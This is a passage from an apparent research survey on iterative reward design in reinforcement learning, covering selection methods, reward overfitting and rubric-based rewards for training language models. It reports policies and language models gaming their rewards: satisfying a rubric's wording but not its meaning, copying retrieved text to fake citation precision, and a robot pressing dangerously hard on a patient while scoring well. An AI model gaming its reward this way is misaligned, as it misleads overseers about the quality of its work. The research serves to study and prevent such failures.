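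Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, d is 1, and a poor candidate falls short by 0.5 on every turn. Ignoring the second term, the limit is about 60 once the best candidate has had 100 turns, which would allow the poor one 120 turns. After the best candidate has had 10,000 turns, the limit is about 600, which would allow the poor one at most 1,200 turns, or 12% as many. ORSO's longest searches had about 1,500 turns in total, so the guarantee is quite loose at this scale, and ORSO's good results are better evidence that it works in practice.

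The proof also assumes that one candidate's accumulated score is never lower than any other's after the same number of turns. This excludes a reward that starts slowly and later overtakes the early leader, which is the case Zhang, Hong and colleagues use to explain why a greedy choice is risky. An earlier, weaker guarantee for the same selection rule does not need this assumption. Neither guarantee helps if all the candidates are bad. ORSO also needs a task score to compare the candidates.

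A designer can divide training time among independent reward drafts as ORSO does, so ORSO's savings are not a reason to prefer revision. ORSO combines the two approaches, starting with a set of first drafts and later having the language model write improved sets.

Stopping unpromising runs early is a simpler alternative. BIRD compares two versions of a search with 24 training runs, tried while developing ERA-U. Both used expert demonstrations. The version that stopped runs early, based on the candidate's own reward, used 10.7 million steps and scored 0.13 higher than RDA. The version without early stopping used 24.8 million steps and scored the same as RDA. This suggests that more than half the steps in the longer search were unnecessary, but three seeds per version are too few to show that stopping early improves the score.

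### Revising the reward while the policy keeps learning

Eureka, CARD and ORSO train each policy with a single reward. A designer could save more samples and compute by changing the reward and continuing to train the same policy, so that a robot that can already stand does not have to relearn how.

One difficulty is that the agent has learned more than a policy. PPO also learns a value estimate V(s), the total future reward it expects from state s. In the simplest version, it judges an action by

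r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. A positive result means that the action turned out better than expected. When the designer changes the reward, r changes at once, but V still reflects the old reward.

The DoorKey search that removed reward flooding shows how large the error can be. With γ = 0.99, the first reward's bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key is worth up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 if the agent holds the key for a very long time. If the same agent had continued training after the revision that removed this bonus, its value estimate would still have included up to 1 point of reward that no longer existed. Until the estimate was corrected, some updates could have pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new policy after every revision.

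Changing the reward partway through training also makes it harder to tell which reward produced the behaviour. Suppose a policy trains for a million steps under reward A and another million under reward B, and then succeeds 80% of the time. B may be a good reward, or it may work only for a robot that has already learned the basics from A. Another million steps under A might have worked just as well. To find out, the designer would have to train one new policy on B alone and another on A for the full two million steps, which would use up much of the training saved by not starting over. Anyone reproducing the policy also needs the whole sequence of rewards, not just the last one.

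#### Blending the old policy with a new one

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, describe a compromise called ROSKA. They note that a policy carried over to a very different reward may learn slowly or not at all, and that a fully trained network can lose some of its ability to learn. ROSKA therefore starts each new policy from

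αθ_best + (1 − α)θ₀

where θ_best stands for the weights of the best policy so far, θ₀ for random weights, and α for a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the policy continues unchanged, and with α = 0 it starts from scratch. For each reward, the system tries 12 values of α in short training runs, using Bayesian optimisation to choose among them, and then continues with the best blend.

The table shows task scores with fixed blends and with ROSKA's search.

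| Starting weights | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (α = 0) | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half of each (α = 0.5) | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| Best earlier policy (α = 1) | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| α chosen by search | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

Carrying over the whole policy more than doubled the score on the robot hand but lowered the humanoid's average, although the humanoid's results varied widely. The best blend seems to depend on the task, which is a reason to search for it.

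Huang and colleagues report that ROSKA improved on Eureka by an average of 95.3% across six tasks while using 89% as many training samples. With 56% as many samples, ROSKA still did clearly better on the robot hand (13.7 against 9.5) and about as well on the other two tasks in the table.

These gains do not show that ROSKA finds better rewards, because its final policy inherits training from earlier rounds, while Eureka's has had only one run. Training a policy on Eureka's best reward for as long as ROSKA's final policy and its predecessors combined would show how much of the gain comes from longer training. In other work, starting from the best earlier policy made little difference when Lee and colleagues added it to Eureka, and it was not among the four choices that clearly helped in BIRD's ablations.

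#### Sharing experience between rewards

LaRes saves simulator steps by keeping a shared store of experience, because the system can relabel recorded steps with a new reward without running the simulator again. If five agents each need a million steps to learn from, they would take five million simulator steps in total when learning separately, but only one million if they shared their recordings and relabeled them with each reward function.

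According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, LaRes uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent collects the next data. This method chooses each agent according to the estimated probability that it is the best, so promising agents act more often but the others can still be chosen.

Relabelling should also help with outdated value estimates, because the agent can correct them using the relabelled recordings before it takes another step. But the method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO cannot do this well because it relies on fresh data from the current policy. The system must also have recorded everything the new reward uses. Wang and colleagues' rewards can depend on earlier events in the episode, such as whether the agent has already received a bonus, so relabelling with them would require replaying whole episodes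 in order.

LaRes saves environment steps but not necessarily computing time, since every agent still has to update its own network. It is therefore most useful where steps are slow or expensive. BIRD includes a version of LaRes, but not in its comparison of six methods, so that comparison does not show how LaRes's savings measure against those of other systems.

### When to train only once

Another training run is worthwhile if the chance that it turns a failure into a success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the value of the compute it uses. Suppose a working policy is worth as much as ten training runs, and testing a revision takes one. If the revision has a 40% chance of fixing a failed reward, the expected gain is four runs, so the designer should continue. If the chance is 5%, the expected gain is half a run, and it is better to stop or to change something other than the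 reward.

The designer can decide whether to revise after seeing the first training result. If the first draft works 80% of the time and each revision works 40% of the time, a designer who stops at the first success and allows at most two revisions needs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.32 training runs on average. A designer who commits to a round of eight candidates uses eight runs even if the first would have been enough. For a task that resembles ones where first drafts usually work, it is sensible to start by training once and looking at the result.

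A single run is also better when there is no task score, reliable judge or person with time to watch, because the results of further runs then can't be used to select or revise the reward. When training has to happen on a physical robot, each run may require so many resources that it makes more sense to put the effort into the prompt and into reading the code before training.

Revision adds relatively little training time if the final policy needs a very long run anyway. If that run takes a week, ten probe runs of an hour each add only 6% to the training time and may prevent a week of training on a bad reward. This works only if an hour is long enough to tell a good reward from a bad one.

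## Whether revision overfits to the score it is judged by

The more training runs a search uses, the more likely it is to keep a reward that scores well for the wrong reason. The reward may work well only with the search's learning algorithm. The policy trained on it may have done well in the tests by chance. Or the score may leave out something the designer cares about, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, and the policy may exploit the omission.

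People call all of these overfitting, but they need different remedies. For a given policy, one can write

observed score = true quality + error in the score + luck

Testing the same policy again changes the luck but not the error in the score. Training with another algorithm produces a different policy, so it can change all three terms.

### Fitting the reward to one learning algorithm

People designed rewards by trial and error long before language models did. The 92% figure that Ma and colleagues cite comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 experts. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers who train self-driving cars how they design rewards. In all eight papers for which they got an answer, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until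 the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit to a setting D₁ if another reward r₂ does worse in that setting but better in general:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

M is the average task score of policies trained with the reward. A setting consists of the learning algorithm, its parameters and the environment, and D is the wider range of settings.

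They looked for such rewards in a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty grid world, where each reward consists of four numbers. They trained a simple algorithm, Q-learning, with 5,196 rewards at several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards by task score in each setting.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The values here were between 0.04 and 0.12. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a value of 0.07, which means they agreed on only about 53.5% of pairs. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 expert-written rewards. Five of the six comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, while PPO and the closely related A2C agreed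 somewhat better, at 0.25.

Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. Each score averages only ten training runs, and the main results include no comparison between two repeats of the same setting, which would show how closely the rankings could agree at best. One retest suggests that chance has a large effect. With one reward, the algorithm DDQN collected 232,055 steps without hunger and A2C only 107. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but was still large and statistically significant.

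In another experiment, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its parameters for the same task. On average, they tried about four rewards each. Booth and colleagues then trained three standard algorithms on these rewards. Among 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their submission with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

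This test probably overstates the problem. It counts even a difference of 20,000 steps out of a possible million, in any one of several comparisons. It also leaves out the algorithm and parameters the person had chosen, so it can't distinguish a reward that fits those choices too closely from one that is simply poor.

Many of the submitted rewards also failed in harder layouts. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of participants had a reward whose best policy solved the task, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. One reward gave the agent 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The agent has only a 39% chance of finishing a nine-step walk to the food without becoming thirsty, so it earns more by staying at the water. Most participants judged how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.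 Language models make much the same mistake when they write step bonuses that an agent can collect by walking in circles.

Fitting a reward closely to one algorithm is harmless if the designer only wants one good policy, because the reward design problem is to find a reward that works with the chosen algorithm. It causes trouble if someone later changes the algorithm or uses the reward to compare algorithms. Best-of-N selection carries the same risk as revision, because it also chooses rewards by training with one algorithm. A one-shot reward can't have been fitted to an algorithm in this way, but there is also no evidence from training that it works with any. The experiments had people adjust four numbers in a small grid world, so they show that this kind of overfitting happens, but not how often it affects rewards written by language models.

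### Keeping a lucky winner

Suppose a search produces 16 policies that each succeed exactly half the time, and tests each one in ten episodes. If F(k) is the chance that a policy succeeds at most k times out of ten, the average success rate of the apparent winner is

(1/10) · Σ (1 − F(k)¹⁶), summed from k = 0 to 9

Suppose 16 policies each have a true success rate of 0.5, and each is tested on 10 independent episodes. The best observed success rate among them averages 0.77, and 59% of the time the best-scoring policy succeeds in eight or more episodes. With 80 policies, the average rises to 0.86.

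Testing the winner in 100 new episodes removes the upward bias in its score, since the new result will be 0.5 on average. Choosing the winner by its score did no harm in this example because all the policies were equally good. When policies differ in quality, the search can also keep a worse one because it scored well by luck.

Testing every candidate more thoroughly reduces both problems but takes more episodes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested each final reward for a simulated spacecraft in 125 landings, with five landings at each of five checkpoints in each of five training runs. If each of the 16 policies had 125 independent tests, the apparent winner would average about 0.58.

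Testing a policy on new episodes corrects only for luck in testing. To correct for a lucky training run, researchers must train new policies with the same reward, as Ma and colleagues did for their final tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does not do this when it compares 80 first drafts with several rounds of revision. Each training run has up to 20 checkpoints, so the top score can be the best of 1,600. Both methods benefit from picking the top score, so this need not favour either one, but the scores are probably too high.

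Luck can do further harm in a revision loop because later rounds build on the winner. Suppose the search keeps its current best reward unless a new one scores higher, as ERA-U does, and the policy trained with that reward has a true success rate of 0.5 but scored 0.8 over ten episodes. A better policy with a true success rate of 0.6 must succeed in at least nine of its ten episodes to replace it, which happens only 4.6% of the time. Even with eight such policies in a round, the search would keep the worse one 68% of the time. Testing the current winner again in every round would avoid this.

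### A score that misses the aim

More testing doesn't help when the score itself is wrong, because repeated tests would give the same misleading score. Suppose the scores of 16 rewards differ partly because some of the resulting policies serve the designer's aim better and partly because some exploit a flaw in the score. If the two effects are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring reward will score about 0.25 above average but be only about 0.125 better at serving the designer's aim.

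Overfitting to the score happens with independent drafts as well as with revisions. But revision could make it worse, because the language model uses earlier scores to write new rewards similar to the ones that scored well. If the best-scoring rewards exploit a flaw in the score, later ones may exploit it more.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares scores with human judgement. Two of its researchers rated 257 recordings of trained policies on how fully each policy completed the task and how natural it looked, meaning whether it did the task in the way they expected. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each recording. The table compares their completion ratings with the scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations compare rankings, so 1 would mean that the policies rank in the same order by rating and by score.

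| Tasks | Recordings | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: robots that assist a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

When the score and the human ratings correlate poorly, either could be wrong. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the score, probably because they often couldn't see whether the robot's tool was touching the person. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the score, which was the benchmark's reference reward. It rewards moving forward in a suitable posture, and the raters often did not accept the resulting movement as walking or crawling.

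Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. This is weak evidence that high scores come from exploiting the reward, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, including those for policies with low scores. At that rate, nine policies chosen at random would all receive the lowest rating about 69% of the time. The high-scoring policies may therefore have looked no worse than the rest.

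The researchers also scripted two policies by hand, and these are better evidence against the reference reward. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both earn about as much of that reward as the high-scoring learned policies. No reward search produced these two policies, so the reference reward itself must be flawed.

The most worrying example comes from Assistax. A robot that had learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, which is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, so even a score that accounts for force can fail to rule out a dangerous amount.

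Overall, 11 of the 75 recordings with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings. Naturalness is also harder to judge. On recordings that both people rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, though the second figure comes from only 17 recordings.

### Whether revision caused the faults

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does not report which round of revision the recordings came from, and it has no comparison group of one-shot rewards. The first drafts may already have produced the same strange movements. The study therefore shows that policies with high scores can behave badly, but it can't show that revision caused this.

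Eureka and several other methods used the reference reward to choose among candidates on Assistax and HumanoidBench, so they could have fitted their rewards to its flaws. But RDA and ERA-U had no access to it during the search, and they didn't achieve consistently successful and natural behaviour on these tasks either, which suggests that overfitting isn't the only cause. Reinforcement learning may also produce odd movements when no part of the reward discourages them.

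Results on the package-pushing task in Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. RDA's early policies already followed the instruction poorly, and Eureka's final policy, after several rounds of revision for success, did no better. However, one task isn't enough to settle the question, and the early policies come from a different system than the final one.

A direct test would compare policies from the first and last rounds of the same searches with the best policies from an equal number of independent drafts. People would rate the policies' behaviour without knowing which method produced each one. If revised rewards led to more unnatural behaviour than independent drafts at the same score, revision would be a likely cause. The test should also include policies trained directly on the reference reward, to show how policies behave without any search.

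The BIRD researchers suspect that stronger search methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the search also optimises for naturalness. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

### Rewards that move away from the reference

Revision generally did not bring a reward closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote, as measured by the EPIC distances described earlier. On Meta-World, significant rises in the distance were more common than falls. The average rise was small, at most 0.06 for any method, while random rewards were about 0.65 from the designers' reward.

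On the MuJoCo tasks, the average distance from the reference grew by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, and did not change for a version of the Gran Turismo method. It fell by 0.10 for CARD, mainly because CARD's first rewards for two tasks were barely closer to the reference than random rewards.

Moving away from the reference is not in itself a sign of overfitting. On both groups of tasks, distance from the reference was almost unrelated to how well the policies scored, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08. The humanoid results also show that a reference reward can poorly reflect what the designer wants, so a search that moves closer to it could reproduce its flaws.

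The measurement could also miss overfitting because it compares the rewards on 1,024 environment steps sampled from a competent policy. Suppose a reward agrees with the reference whenever a robot picks up an object properly but also gives credit for knocking the object into place. A competent policy never knocks the object, so the distance would not reveal the difference.

### Scores and algorithms that the search has not used

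The simplest check is to hold back a second score and use it only on the finished policy. This can expose a serious fault, as with the scratching robot, which did well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward that represents human preferences. The two scores must not share a flaw, however. *A Bird's-Eye View* also scores humanoid walking by forward speed, but a robot that flails its limbs while moving at the right speed would do well on that too. The second score also stops being an independent check if the designer keeps revising until it improves.

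Unfamiliar environments can serve a similar purpose. Booth and colleagues exposed many faulty rewards by moving the food and water to opposite corners. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that chooses such environments automatically. In one driving example, the method found a fairly empty road with two other vehicles where the reward made the car crash, although a standard rule of thumb would have rated the road as easy. In experiments, it helped recover good rewards better than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. But the designer in those experiments was a program with a known true reward, and a real designer might not recognise or correct the faults as reliably.

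To check whether the reward is overfit to one algorithm, the designer can train a second algorithm on the final reward and a few runners-up. This is worth the compute mainly when other people will reuse the reward. If the reward fails, the cause may be the second algorithm or its parameters, so it helps to include a reward known to work with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it, so that researchers can change the second without changing how they measure success.

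### Comparing a reward with human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training run once suitable recordings exist. A person ranks recordings of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same recordings by total reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

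(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a reward gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer the parked car. Adding a policy that always drives safely and one that always crashes makes four policies, or six pairs. The reward's ranking matches people's on five of the six, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty to 100 lowers the risky policy's average to −1, which puts it below staying parked and raises the coefficient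 to 1.

Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the behaviours compared start from the same distribution of states and their rewards continue indefinitely. This is useful because such shaping doesn't change which policy is best either.

In a first study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task score, which was also used to judge the policies. The study therefore shows that a ranking of 12 recordings can convey what the score measures, but it doesn't show that such a ranking can correct a flawed score.

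The later spacecraft study used real human judgements. One of the researchers chose the better recording in 148 pairs, and participants then adjusted eight reward weights to match these choices. The final rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient led to successful landings on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the difference is large but very uncertain. Adjusting the weights also took a lot of work, as even the participants who saw the coefficient made 44 changes on average.

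Muslimani and colleagues then had a program learn the weights from the 148 pairs by maximising an approximation of the coefficient. Policies trained with these weights succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained with the environment's own reward. A reward chosen for its agreement with human rankings can therefore still be harder to learn from, or reward the wrong behaviour in situations the recordings don't cover.

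A revision loop could use the coefficient to reject rewards that contradict human judgement, much as CARD uses its ranking check. But this can only catch kinds of failure that appear in the recordings. If none of them shows a robot pressing too hard, the ranking can't test whether a reward penalises excessive force. And if the language model revises its rewards to raise the coefficient, the coefficient becomes another score that it can overfit, so the final reward has to be checked on new recordings.

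### Treating the reward as evidence of intent

The checks so far look for faults in a reward before anyone relies on it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead assume that some faults will remain. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind, rather than as a complete definition of the goal.

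The method describes a reward by its weights on features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. If w is the written set of weights and w* the true one, the method assumes that

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the average true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that works well there. The larger β is, the more the agent trusts the designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probable true ones.

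In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. Suppose the true weight on lava is either 0 or −10, and the agent considers both equally likely at first. The training map contains no lava, so both weights produce the same behaviour there, and the agent still considers them equally likely after seeing the written reward. On a new map, a shortcut through one square of lava saves four steps, worth 1 each. Taking it gains 4 if lava is harmless and loses 6 if it is not. A cautious agent goes around, whereas one that takes the written reward literally drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their cautious agent did much better than the literal one in grid worlds of this kind.

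The method is harder to apply to large problems. An exact calculation would have to work out the behaviour produced by every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers use approximations. The agent also needs features that distinguish lava from familiar ground, or at least raw observations in which lava looks unusual. A very cautious agent may also avoid harmless new situations.

Inverse reward design assumes that the policy's behaviour in the training environment is roughly what the designer wanted. This assumption also matters if a language model has revised the reward. The final version is reasonable evidence of people's intent if they chose it because they liked what the policy did in training, but if a program chose it by a flawed score, it is mainly evidence of what the score rewards. Inverse reward design would not have prevented the scratching robot's excessive force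 either, because the robot pressed too hard in the environment where it was trained.

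## Scoring rubrics for training language models, fixed or revised

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on tasks that no program can grade. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but not whether medical advice is complete and safe. For such tasks, the reward can come from a rubric, a written list of criteria. The designer can write the rubric once, before training, or revise it as the model changes.

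### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use fixed rubrics. A language model reads a prompt and a reference answer and writes between seven and 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, the policy, which is itself a language model, writes 16 answers to the prompt. Another language model, the grader, marks each answer against the criteria. In the simplest version the reward is

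r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion j and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that gets the essential fact wrong but satisfies the other three still receives 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt:

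A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Answers with a positive A become more likely. A criterion that all 16 answers satisfy has no effect, because it raises every reward equally.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the grader used in training rated each answer from 1 to 10 without other guidance, and 31.7% when that grader could also see a reference answer. With a rubric written from the reference answer, the model scored 35.9%, slightly more than with the doctors' rubrics (34.8%). In this experiment, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up marks.

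This is one-shot design, since no information from training reaches the model that writes the criteria.

### What a fixed rubric misses

As the policy improves, its answers all start to get similar scores under a fixed rubric. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, the reward under fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s out of 100 within about 25 training steps and stayed there.

A policy can also satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its meaning, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls linguistic reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and an independent measure of quality, and finds that hacking begins late in training. A short trial of a fixed rubric could therefore miss it.

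A rubric can also be faulty because it leaves out a criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. If the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky, an answer padded with irrelevant chemistry gets full marks.

### Adding criteria during training

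Rezaei and colleagues start from human-written rubrics and add criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the language model o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version of it. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new criteria. About eight criteria remain after it removes duplicates. The grader then marks the current answers against the old and new criteria together, so the new criteria apply to the same answers that prompted them.

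They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. The first three columns below come from the general training and the last two from the science and mathematics training. The rubric scores use only human-written criteria and prompts held back from training. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test.

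| Rubric used in training | General rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Fixed, human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

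The largest gain over fixed rubrics, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is 1.9 points, which is fewer than four of its 198 questions.

The version with single answers is the most useful comparison because o3-mini is given one answer from the policy before training, so the new criteria cannot reflect anything the policy has learned since. This version still achieves 1.9 of the 2.2 points gained on the general rubric score and 1.7 of the 2.3 on the expert one. By these two measures, most of the benefit came from having more criteria. Pairs did better on the other tests, but with pairs o3-mini both compares answers and is given current ones. Testing pairs of answers from before training would show which of these differences matters.

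The added criteria also take more compute. Rezaei and colleagues grade 16 answers per prompt, so the eight comparisons add 50% more model calls, and the grader must check each answer against more criteria. They did not give the fixed rubric the same extra compute, for example by grading every answer twice and averaging. In a smaller reproduction, *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports 32 judge calls per step with fixed rubrics and 40 with this method.

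Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true reward includes criteria that the rubric lacks, the error in the direction of each training update is at most

√(E[‖∇ log π‖²]) · Σ|wⱼ|

where π is the policy's probability of an answer and the sum runs over the weights of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the new criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight, which o3-mini cannot guarantee.

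### Evolving rubrics for research questions

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, the system runs a search for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes scoring criteria from the results. These criteria stay in place throughout training, but GPT-4.1 adds others at every step after reading the model's latest answers and searches. It adds positive criteria for useful new facts and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.

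To limit the amount of grading, the system deletes added criteria on which all answers score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. This rule can delete a criterion that fixed a problem. For example, once the policy stops copying, every answer passes the criterion against copying, so the system deletes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

The policy started from Qwen3-8B, which was first trained on examples of good searches. Without the evolving criteria, its average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Shao and colleagues trained both versions for the same number of steps but did not account for the extra GPT-4.1 calls and grading that the evolving criteria required.

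Improving the first draft of the rubric had an effect of similar size. In a 500-step test with fixed rubrics, criteria written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without one. The two experiments differ in length and benchmarks, so they do not show whether a better first draft or later revision helps more.

### Rewriting existing criteria

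Both of these methods add criteria but leave the original ones in place. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites, reweights and deletes existing criteria. One language model diagnoses each answer, and GPT-5.1 revises the rubric using the diagnoses and a record of earlier problems and edits. A rubric shared by all prompts can change at every step, while one written for a single prompt changes when that prompt comes up again. After 400 steps with AMARIS's prompt-specific rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.0 on HealthBench and 41.6 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31.2 and 37.6 with the fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues.

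Part of this difference may come from which model wrote the rubrics, since GPT-5.1 made the revisions and the older GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the fixed rubrics. Diagnosing every answer takes a second model call in addition to the grading. The reported standard deviations come from testing the same trained model five times, so they don't capture differences between training runs.

A revised rubric may help because it changes as the policy improves, or because its last version is better than its first. Training a new policy on the last version from the start can separate these explanations, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports such a test. Its method revised between 30% and 61% of the criteria, depending on the data set, but retraining with the final rubric alone recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the gain in two comparisons. This favours the first explanation, possibly because requirements that help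 a policy late in training give a new one little to learn from. But such percentages are unstable when the gain is small. If the full gain is 2 points, an error of 1 point in the retrained policy's score changes the recovered share by 50 percentage points.

*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single rubric revision. It trains a model to write scripts in three production styles and splits each run at a checkpoint. One branch keeps the old rubric and the other uses the revised one, with the same data in the same order. GPT-5.4 then scores both branches on fixed measures. The revised branch's average lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. It finished ahead in all three styles, which would happen one time in eight if the revision made no difference. A third branch, with a new rubric written without seeing the trained model's answers, would show whether the feedback caused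 the improvement.

### Exploits in a weighted sum

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose while the policy got worse. The policy is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. Its reward is the sum of five terms, all computed by a program. One measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, and another is a bonus for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appear in the retrieved text. The other three penalize using many searches, repeating them or formatting them wrongly.

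At step 500, the policy answered about 26.8% of test questions exactly right. At step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent a second collapse.

Verma argues that changing the weights in such a sum would only move the exploit, because the policy could still earn the other terms without being right. The proposed remedy is a gate:

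reward = c + c · σ(c) · b

Here c is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and b is the grounding bonus minus the penalties. The function σ(c) = 1/(1 + exp(−c)) is 0.73 when c is 1. A completely wrong answer has c = 0 and receives no reward.

Three hypothetical policies show how far the argument holds. Each answer is either fully right or fully wrong, and b is the same in either case.

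| Policy | Correct answers | b | Plain sum | b cut to a third | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.303 | 0.290 |
| B | 20% | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.244 |
| C | 25% | 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.305 |

Cutting b to a third puts A barely ahead of B, and C still ranks first, as expected from Verma's argument. The gate puts B well behind A, but C still ranks first, so a policy can get a higher reward by giving up a few correct answers. The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is wrong, so pointless searches go unpenalized on questions the policy cannot answer.

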